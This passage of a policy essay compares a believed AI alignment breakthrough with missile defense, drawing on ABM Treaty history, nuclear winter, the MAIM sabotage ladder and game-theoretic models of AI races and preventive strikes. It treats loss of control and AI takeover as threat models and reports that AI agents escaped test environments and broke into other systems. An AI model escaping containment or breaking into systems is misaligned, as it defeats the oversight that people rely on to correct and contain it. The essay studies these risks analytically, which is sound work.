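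At Reykjavik the Soviet Union offered large cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit SDI. The Soviets dropped that demand in 1987. Podvig attributes this partly to their confidence that countermeasures would work, and concludes that plans for them helped Soviet leaders go ahead with reductions. A rival that expects to defeat a missile shield at low cost has less need to enlarge its arsenal.

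Podvig also finds that much of the apparent response to SDI had other origins. The Skif laser dated from 1976, and the government had approved Moscow's next missile defenses in 1978. Defense industry officials used the American program to win money for projects they already wanted. The Soviet Union developed an aircraft-launched anti-satellite missile in response to a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI. Because so few of the projects were new, Podvig rejects the popular claim that SDI imposed a ruinous burden on the Soviet economy.

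### After the American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger of missile attack by "rogue states" such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

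START II had never entered into force, so abandoning it removed no existing limit on Russia, but the decision still had practical consequences. In 2003 Russia chose to deploy additional SS-19 missiles with multiple warheads, and President Vladimir Putin boasted that they could penetrate any missile defense.

Russia did not respond with a larger arsenal, however. In May 2002, between the notice and the withdrawal, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads. Putin said the withdrawal posed no immediate danger. The two countries agreed on further cuts in New START in 2010. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate in 2001 that Russia would have no incentive to spend scarce resources on overcoming American defenses. He was largely right about the number of weapons in those years, but Russia did spend resources on designing weapons to overcome the defenses.

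In February 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead whose path through the atmosphere is hard for missile defenses to predict, and presented it as an answer to American defense plans. On 1 March 2018 Putin unveiled new weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. They included a hypersonic glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. An unnamed American official dismissed Putin's claims as largely "boastful untruths."

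The glider's history complicates Putin's explanation. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in 1987 to defeat SDI and flew it twice in 1990, so the American withdrawal may at most have revived the project. Russia had to replace aging Soviet missiles in any case, and Putin gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. The cruise missile and the drone are harder to explain as routine replacement. Russia's ballistic missiles could already overwhelm the small American shield, so such weapons make the most military sense against a much larger one.

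The Bush administration planned 10 interceptors by the end of 2004 and up to 100 later. Russian planners had reason to wonder whether the United States would stop at 100. Sankaran writes that American officials ridiculed Russian concerns that the ship-based SM-3 interceptor could stop intercontinental missiles. By 2020 the United States had scheduled a test of the SM-3 against an intercontinental-range target.

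China had more reason to worry, because in 2004 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, few enough for even a small shield to matter. American intelligence expected it to have 75 to 100 warheads aimed mainly at the United States by 2015, and its force has since grown well beyond that. Admiral James Ellis, then head of American nuclear forces, predicted that better defenses would give Russia and China a greater incentive to expand. But China had begun modernizing its missiles more than a decade before 2004, and the Bush administration argued that it would continue with or without an American shield. China's greater wealth and its fear of American counterforce weapons could account for much of the growth.

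Peters's claim that American defenses have not set off arms races therefore fits Russia's warhead totals in the 2000s better than its weapon design. The cause remains uncertain in China's case.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a shield, later known as Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those by "peer" adversaries. This broke with two decades of official assurances that American defenses were not meant to stop a Russian or Chinese attack.

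The Pentagon's plan is narrower than the order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on national leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including lasers or other directed-energy weapons.

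Estimates of the cost differ just as widely. Guetlein has put it at $185 billion over 10 years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design.

Golden Dome may also include interceptors in orbit. The ABM Treaty would have banned even testing them. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests for such interceptors. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and the Pentagon has not yet decided whether to build a full constellation.

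Russia and China had objected to American defenses long before the order. Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called in 2019 for an end to the "unrestricted development of the global anti-missile system," and repeated the message in 2022. In May 2025 the two governments jointly described Golden Dome as deeply destabilizing. Such statements are easy to make, and both countries have an interest in discouraging the program whatever they privately think of it. New Russian or Chinese missiles will also be hard to attribute to Golden Dome, because both countries were modernizing their forces before 2025.

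If their military planners reason as the Pentagon did about Moscow, they will prepare for the shield that Trump ordered, and perhaps for a better one, even if Guetlein builds something much smaller.

### Attacks on the shield itself

No nuclear power has attacked a rival to stop it from completing a missile defense. The closest thing on record is a set of American war plans. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes how, in 1968, American planners aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, about a tenth of the land-based force, at Soviet missile defenses so that the rest of an American attack could get through.

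The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article estimates that this came to about eight one-megaton warheads for each interceptor site, when a couple would have been enough to destroy it. The practice continued into 1991, when the plan assigned 69 warheads to a single new radar near Moscow. The defenses thus drew more nuclear weapons toward the city they were supposed to protect.

These attacks would have come at the start of a general nuclear war. They are evidence that planners took even a weak shield seriously, but not that a government would start a war to prevent one. Sankaran notes that many American analysts in the early Cold War feared a Soviet first strike if the Soviet Union gained an advantage in missile defense. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarizes interviews suggesting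 that Soviet leaders never ruled out striking first. The interviews concern crises in general and do not connect a first strike with an American shield.

The history therefore supports the prediction of offensive countermeasures much more strongly than the prediction of preemptive attack. But the absence of an attack is weak evidence about what would happen if a state neared a defense that could stop a rival's full retaliation. No state has come close to completing one, and the ABM Treaty helped keep both superpowers far from that point for 30 years.

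## Fear of one's own AI and fear of a rival's response

A president with a perfect missile shield would have no reason to fear Moscow's retaliation, but a perfect alignment method would remove only the fear of the AI that American laboratories were building. Beijing could still respond to that AI.

The analogy therefore works only if fear of one's own AI restrains states roughly as fear of retaliation did. The nuclear age includes one close test of that idea.

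### Self-deterrence

*Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (Michaels, 2024) defines self-deterrence as restraint that comes from "a fear of consequences other than those threatened by the adversary," such as angry allies, unrest at home or the burden of occupying a conquered country. Around 1980, the CIA expected that the Soviet Union could overcome Iranian resistance within 14 weeks but would probably need 300,000 to 500,000 troops to hold the country. That gave Moscow good reason to stay out of Iran whatever Washington threatened.

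The missile defense analogy needs a narrower meaning, limited to harm that a state's own action would do to it without any enemy response. This covers an AI that escapes its makers but not the Iranian case, where the harm would have come from Iranian guerrillas.

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Jervis used the term "self-deterrence" for states that scare themselves with imagined dangers. British leaders in the 1930s, for example, greatly exaggerated the damage German bombers could do, which made their policy more timid. Because such a fear depends largely on belief, it can also disappear while the danger stays the same. This would happen to a state's fear of its own AI if the state believed in an alignment breakthrough that did not work.

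### Nuclear winter as a test

Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that could follow a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The attacker's own people could starve even if nobody fired back.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) put the threshold for such a disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Destroying the other superpower's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500. Sagan argued that a first strike would therefore be suicidal, "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate."

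In *Self-assured destruction* (2012), Robock and Toon argue that the much smaller arsenals of the 2010s could still produce a nuclear winter. For a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over cities, they cite predictions that farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20 percent for four years and 10 percent for a decade. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapons* (2018) leaves out retaliation to isolate the effect on the attacker. It examines whether the attacking country could feed itself, without trade or industry, after a 10 to 20 percent fall in world food production.

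A missile shield stops incoming warheads, but it can't stop this smoke, which would rise from the enemy's burning cities and spread around the world. Sagan added that a shield might not prevent a nuclear winter in a two-sided war either. Optimistic estimates had 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles getting through, and the arsenals of 1983 were so large that this could be enough to cause one.

The closest nuclear counterpart of an alignment method is an accurate, low-yield warhead that burrows into the ground before exploding. Such warheads could destroy silos with little fire or soot, and several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. They would free their owner from self-deterrence, so Sagan called them the "perfect" first-strike weapon. He warned that the other side might see their development as a sign of interest in a disabling attack and build more missile defenses in response.

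A state that kept an alignment breakthrough to itself would be in a similar position. It would have less to fear from its own actions, so its rival might think it was preparing to act. But the rival would also benefit, since China, for example, would be safer if American AI were less likely to escape and threaten it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have gained little from an attack that destroyed its silos but spared the climate.

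The same technology can also serve a defensive purpose. Baum (2015) developed the idea of "winter-safe deterrence," meaning forces that could meet nuclear states' deterrence goals without risking a nuclear winter. A rival might struggle to tell whether a government wanted such forces to make deterrence safer or to make an attack possible.

There is little sign that fear of nuclear winter has changed nuclear planning. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes four decades of disagreement between university scientists, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly do not. Ross notes that the Defense Department's assessments covered only immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. Congress asked for a review of the science, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025)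 found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to their effects on climate. Zhao (2026), in *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*, summarizes a recent article in which Robock and Lili Xia argue that military strategies still rest on dangerous underestimates of the global effects.

People also used the theory to support policies they already preferred. Rueter and Kalil found in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* that doves used it to argue for arms control and mutual assured destruction, while hawks used it to argue for new weapons and even missile defense.

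Fear of losing control of AI has some of the same weaknesses, because it rests on forecasts that nobody can fully test in advance. Sagan remarked that the long-term effects of nuclear war can be tested by experiment only once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes almost the same point about the later stages of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without people. But AI can produce smaller failures first. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes recent cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other systems. Such incidents could make the fear of losing control more convincing than the fear of nuclear winter has ever been.

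Leaders may still knowingly accept the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of that at three in a million.

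### How the threat of sabotage would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on fear of what a rival will do. When a state begins a project that could put it far ahead, such as an intelligence recursion, its rivals conclude that they are in danger whether the state loses control of the resulting AI or keeps it. They prepare to disable the project and warn the state that they will. If the state believes them, it holds back because it expects them to disable the project before it is finished.

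Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most severe:

- **Spying:** intelligence agencies read developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, tamper with the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or make chips fail more often.
- **Open cyberattacks:** hackers shut down data centers, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
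- **Physical attacks:** missiles or other weapons destroy data centers or the plants that power them.
- **Wider hostilities:** the attacker strikes many data centers at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the very top, nuclear explosions high above a country to destroy its electronics.

Hendrycks and colleagues invoke the ABM Treaty when discussing bunkers, not alignment. They recommend formal understandings that states will not fortify their largest data centers against attack, just as the treaty ensured that each side's missiles could get through. A fortified data center resembles a missile shield more than an alignment method does, because it defeats an enemy's attack. Fortification may also be impractical, since Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long as building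 a standard data center and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter as reliably as the threat of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke an attack. Rivals may also struggle to tell how far a project has advanced. Sabotage might fail, since the owner can rebuild data centers or move the work elsewhere, and it could lead to retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

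Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no state has yet taken down the American power grid. Analysts at the RAND Corporation object that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even if the state continues, the threat forces it to spend resources on protection and pushes it toward less dangerous kinds of research.

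Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of all three. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they imply that sabotage is a serious possibility and an unreliable restraint.

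### What alignment does to the threat of sabotage

An alignment method can strengthen or weaken a rival's reasons for sabotage, depending on how the rival views a superintelligence under its owner's control, even though the method cannot stop a missile or catch a spy.

Suppose Beijing puts the harm from an escaped American superintelligence at 100, and the harm from one that Washington controls at 80. If an American superintelligence has an even chance of escaping, its expected harm to China is 90. An alignment method that cuts the chance of escape to 10 percent lowers the expected harm only to 82, so Beijing has almost as much reason to attack the project as before. But Washington now has less to fear from going ahead. If the method raises the chance of an American attempt from 20 to 60 percent, the expected harm to China, taking into account the chance of an attempt, rises from 18 to about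 49.

If Beijing instead put the harm from American control at 20, the same method would cut the expected harm of an attempt from 60 to 28. The overall figure would rise only from 12 to about 17, and the case for sabotaging a project already under way would be much weaker. The numbers are invented, but the result depends on how much worse Beijing thinks an escaped AI would be than American control. Delaney's view that an escaped AI would be no better for Beijing than American dominance is close to the first case, while a China that feared extinction much more than American power would be closer to the second.

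Alignment could in principle reduce fear of American control as well. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. An alignment method would make this promise technically possible. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would have to believe that the rule was in place.

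Solving alignment could also remove a face-saving reason for backing down. Delaney notes that the United States could yield to sabotage without appearing weak by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. A government that had just announced it had resolved those concerns could not easily give that explanation.

A rival might be able to bring back a country's fear of its own AI. In Delaney's account, China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have hidden it, leaving the United States unsure whether to trust its own models. An alignment method that worked on an untouched system might not work on a corrupted one. Such sabotage would also cost much less than a missile strike.

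Wildeford and Delaney say nuclear deterrence is stable partly because it is hard to lose control of a nuclear weapon. A warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it. A perfectly aligned AI would likewise stay under its owner's control, so it would be safe for its owner to keep but still dangerous to everyone else.

### Four fears

Solving alignment would leave other dangers in place. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats three catastrophic risks as separate: takeover by a misaligned AI, use of an aligned AI to dominate the world, and a preventive war to stop a rival. Each rests on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is little reason to dismiss the others.

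The table is from the perspective of a state that has acquired an alignment method or a missile shield, and both are assumed to work as intended. A private breakthrough is one the state keeps to itself, and a shared one is also available to its rival.

| Fear | Private alignment breakthrough | Shared alignment breakthrough | Missile shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own AI escapes control | Falls | Falls | No change |
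| A rival's AI escapes control | No direct change; rises if the rival cuts corners to catch up | Falls, if the rival uses the method | No change |
| A rival controls a stronger AI | Falls, if the state uses the method to pull ahead | Remains; may rise, because the rival can now control AI it would have been afraid to build | Little change, since missiles are only one of the dangers |
| A rival sabotages its AI | Remains, and probably rises | Remains while either side could pull ahead, although fear of an escape is no longer a motive | Falls somewhat for missile strikes; no change for spies and hackers |

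The missile shield barely changes any of the fears in the table, which leaves out nuclear retaliation, the fear the shield was invented to reduce. The private breakthrough most clearly affects the state's fear of its own AI. For the rival, it makes a stronger AI under someone else's control more likely. The missile comparison fits best here, because a shield also reassures its owner and alarms the other side.

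A shared alignment breakthrough protects both states from AI accidents but does not change their rivalry. Two states with identical missile shields would also worry about which could improve its weapons faster, but the shields would at least reduce the damage from an attack. A shared alignment method does not protect either state from a hostile AI that works as its owner wants.

### Whether governments feel the fear today

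If fear of losing control is already holding governments back, a breakthrough would remove that restraint. The 2026 statements express a lot of concern but show little sign that governments are holding back.

Chinese officials and researchers have discussed the danger publicly. In an interview with the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that making superintelligence safe for everyone would require global cooperation, and that it was better to slow down slightly than to rush into disaster. Thorbecke reports that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a possible self-accelerating trend in AI. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May to open government talks on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University collection.

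According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a mid-November essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), which the head of a government research academy had published in the same journal in May, cited President Xi Jinping's view that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for China.

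Chinese companies have kept going too. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea." Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the Chinese approach as acknowledging the risks at the top and releasing products anyway. But the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe. Both accounts may be right, since China could prepare for these dangers without slowing its AI development.

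President Trump's tone on AI has changed more than U.S. policy. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax." In early November, according to Reuters, he no longer minded guardrails, provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither remark commits either country to building AI more slowly, and Trump's condition shows that he feared falling behind China more than he feared AI itself.

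The people who build the systems express the most alarm. Researchers at the American AI company Anthropic warned in September that more powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Parekh describes a series of essays in which the leaders of American laboratories discuss loss of control and ask for government checks, and some laboratories have since proposed limits on capability. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, written the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, reports new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in quick succession.

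This mismatch has several possible explanations. Laboratory leaders may fear a competitor's AI more than their own, as some game models of racing predict. They may expect to solve the problem along the way. Or the warnings may serve their interests. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. If the first explanation is right, an alignment breakthrough would remove little restraint, because fear of their own AI is not holding leaders back much. The second implies that confidence in alignment is already encouraging people to build before anyone has a method that justifies it.

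Self-deterrence is hard to detect even in wars that ended long ago. Germany did not use poison gas against Poland in 1939, although Poland could hardly have retaliated in kind. Michaels can offer only plausible explanations, including bad memories of the previous war and fear of international opinion. A government that privately cancelled an AI experiment because its scientists were frightened might leave no public trace of the decision for decades.

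The clearest test would come when a state or company had to decide whether to hand its AI research over to AI entirely. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading companies are planning for that step. None of the 2026 statements from Washington or Beijing commits either government to delaying it. On this evidence, an alignment breakthrough today would remove little observable restraint, but it could remove much more if fear of one's own AI grows as that decision gets closer.

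## Why a believed alignment breakthrough could start a race or a strike

A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, xarkn, in *xarkn's shortform*, calls solving alignment without international cooperation "actively destabilizing." Success would remove the shared danger that had been "the primary brake on racing," so competition would look more attractive and conflict would become more likely. The post makes the claim in one sentence. The full argument has four steps:

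1. A state trusts an alignment method enough to build AI that it would otherwise have been afraid to build.
2. It expects to gain by building that AI before its rivals do.
3. Its rivals notice.
4. They race to catch up, or they attack the project.

The argument also assumes that fear of losing control was holding the state back, and there is little sign of that so far.

### Objections to the four steps

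A cautious government might not trust the method, and its experts would probably disagree about it. But one convinced developer can start a race. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone. If ten laboratories independently judge a flawed method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will accept it.

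The gain from going first may be smaller than the state expects, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons, and it may go to very few people. xarkn points out that almost nobody in a country would personally control its superintelligence, so almost everyone has reason to prefer that no single actor did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that whoever ran such a project would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. This is a good reason for a democracy to be wary, but it may matter less to the few leaders who decide whether to race, since they are the most likely to end up with the power.

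Rivals could easily miss an alignment method, since it might be only a change in how a laboratory trains its models. They are more likely to notice what the state does with it. Katzke and Futerman expect construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity to reveal a superintelligence project, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A rival that saw the project speed up would still have to guess whether the state had made a breakthrough or become less careful.

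If the rival noticed nothing, the state would be more tempted to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms whose new capabilities can stay hidden until deployment. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its competitor reacts, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a safe pace.

Rivals might also notice and do nothing drastic. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

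Trying to catch up is much easier than going to war, but it has its own dangers. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A government would have far more at stake than these participants, which could make it either more careful or more desperate.

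### A worked example

A small game can show how a change in confidence alone could start a race. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Let p be the states' estimate of the chance that a racing state keeps control of the AI it builds. If it loses control, both states lose 100. If one state races alone and keeps control, it gains 25 and its rival loses 25. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's AI matters.

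A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 25p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8. It expects to lose 25 at p = 0.6 and to gain 12.5 at p = 0.9.

| What the states do | Payoffs at p = 0.6 | Payoffs at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | Racer −25, rival −55 | Racer +12.5, rival −32.5 |
| Both race | −40 each | −10 each |

At p = 0.6 the game is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. Either will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will race is below 62.5 percent. At p = 0.9 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing has a higher payoff whatever the other state does, so both race, and each gets −10 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back.

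These choices depend on what the states believe. If both believe p is 0.9 but it is really 0.6, they race and each loses 40 on average.

The table assumes that both states have the same method. Suppose only one has it, so its p is 0.9 and its rival's is still 0.6. If that state races, the rival expects to lose 32.5 by holding back and 28.75 by racing too. The rival therefore has a slight reason to race with its less reliable methods, which would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent. The state with the breakthrough would then expect to lose 21.25 instead of gaining the 12.5 it had hoped for. If it foresaw this response and visibly held back, its rival would have no reason to race either, and both would get 0.

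Racing may also reduce the confidence that made it attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race leaves less time for safety research before developers reach each level of capability, so less of it will be done. If haste cut p from 0.9 to 0.75, racing alone would again have an expected loss of 6.25. A state that ignored this effect would base its decision to race on a value of p that held only if it didn't rush.

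The comparison with missile defense fails from the rival's point of view. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the rival's expected loss from the other state's attempt falls from 55 to 32.5, because the AI is less likely to escape and harm both states. A better missile shield offers the rival no such benefit, because it makes the owner's warheads safer to fire without making them less destructive.

The breakthrough can still hurt the rival by making an attempt more likely. In this game, the rival is worst off when p is just above 0.8, because the other state is then barely confident enough to race alone and the rival expects to lose about 40. Further improvements in the method reduce that loss toward 25, whereas each improvement in a missile shield makes a rival less secure.

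### When domination is as bad as extinction

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, so that being at a rival's mercy is as bad for them as human extinction. In the game, this assumption raises the loss from domination from 25 to 100.

The rival then expects to lose 100 if the other state races alone, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. Because the alignment method does not reduce this expected loss, it becomes much more like a missile shield. Trust is also harder to keep, because at p = 0.6 a state now races if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above 40 percent, compared with 62.5 percent before.

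In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to building superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers a superintelligence under Chinese control as bad as one that escapes control. It goes ahead because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. At 60 percent confidence, it would go ahead only if it thought a Chinese project more than 40 percent likely. At 99 percent, a likelihood just over 1 percent would be enough. A breakthrough would thus let a state race on much weaker evidence about its rival.

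They nonetheless conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, because racing has dangers besides loss of control. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

An alignment method does not remove the other dangers, which are war with the rival and the concentration of power at home. Suppose that racing alone in the worked game could provoke a war that lowered the racer's payoff by 100. At p = 0.9, an 11 percent chance of such a war would cancel the gain from racing. Even with perfect control, a 20 percent chance would cancel it. A rival's threats could therefore replace the restraint that the breakthrough removed, if the racing state believed them.

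Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state would gain the most from superintelligence under the conditions that gave it the least reason to trust its methods of control. They think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if AI capabilities improved extremely quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would leave very little time to develop new methods of control, and existing ones might not work on far more capable systems.

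### A rival that doubts the breakthrough

Suppose one state believes p is 0.9 and starts to race, while its rival thinks the new method is worthless and p is still 0.6 for both. The rival can attack the project, which would certainly stop it, but the rival would lose 35 from the retaliation.

- If the rival thinks the method is worthless, it expects to lose 55 by holding back, 40 by racing and 35 by attacking. It attacks.
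- If it thinks the method works, it expects to lose 32.5 by holding back, 28.75 by racing and 35 by attacking. It races.

A government that thinks its rival's missile shield is worthless can still rely on its own ability to retaliate, and it mainly worries that the rival will take reckless risks. A government that thinks its rival's alignment method is worthless also worries about recklessness, but retaliation can't protect it from an escaped AI.

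Instead of attacking, a rival that doubts the method might try to convince the other state that p is below 0.8, which would make racing alone unattractive. But the rival would have a motive to give the same warning even if the method worked, so the other state might not listen.

The rival's doubt about the method matters only because the rival considers an escape worse than domination. If it rated them equally, it would expect to lose 100 by holding back and 62.5 by racing, whatever it thought of the method, so an attack costing 35 would be its best choice. An attack that led to a nuclear war costing 100 would never be worthwhile in this game. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might attack with hackers or conventional weapons if it thought the conflict would stay limited.

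A state with a real breakthrough has an interest in avoiding a preventive attack by its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by credibly showing restraint, though it does not claim that this is the most promising approach. Adversaries might only need to believe that the restraint would last until the strategic situation had changed.

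### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In the worked game, a worse catastrophe makes a state less willing to race alone. If losing control meant a loss of 200, p would have to be above 0.89 for racing alone to be worthwhile. But once the rival is racing, that loss cancels out, as it does in Tan's account of a race already under way, and racing too beats holding back by 25p.

Tan's full model works out how large the prize must be to start such a race. V is again the prize, I the cost of the investment and D the harm to each state, and π is the chance that the AI is aligned. If the winner takes everything, a state does better by going first when V exceeds I/π, but it can expect to come out ahead only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region," where the state deploys at an expected loss.

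With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.6, a state deploys once the prize is worth 16.7, although it should wait until the prize is worth 83.3. If an alignment breakthrough raises π to 0.9 for both states, these thresholds fall to 11.1 and 22.2. The race starts at a slightly smaller prize, but the range of prizes for which racing is irrational shrinks by five-sixths. On this model, a real breakthrough that both states shared would be very good news.

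A breakthrough is more dangerous when a state believes only it has made one. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates the "saviour premium," which is D multiplied by the difference between the state's own chance of building aligned AI and its rival's. With chances of 0.9 and 0.6 and D at 100, the premium is 30. That is more than the investment of 10, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, to keep its less careful rival from doing so. The premium grows with D, so a greater fear of catastrophe now speeds up the race. Tan sees similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

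Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack survives as long as its rival also holds back, so a worse war makes an attack less attractive. In the worked game, the size of the catastrophe likewise restrains two states at p = 0.6 that trust each other, but not a state that is sure its rival is racing. A believed breakthrough can replace that trust with certainty that the rival is racing, because it gives one of the states a reason to move.

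### Less danger or faster safety research

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes a similar choice, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It finds four possible situations, depending on how bad the catastrophe seems, how far ahead one state is and how much the winner gains. Both states may pause, both may race, or each may be willing to pause only if the other does. In the fourth, the leader pauses out of caution, but the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

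An alignment breakthrough would lower the 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance fell to 3 percent, the catastrophe would have to seem five times as bad to carry the same expected loss, and two states that had been willing to pause together might start to race. In the model, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable also makes pausing rational in more cases, so a breakthrough that made superintelligence look more achievable would weaken that reason to pause.

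*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reports a comparable pattern among firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot monitor one another well, the race turns into a war of attrition.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that, unlike those in the worked game, can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full sprint, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the gap widens. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

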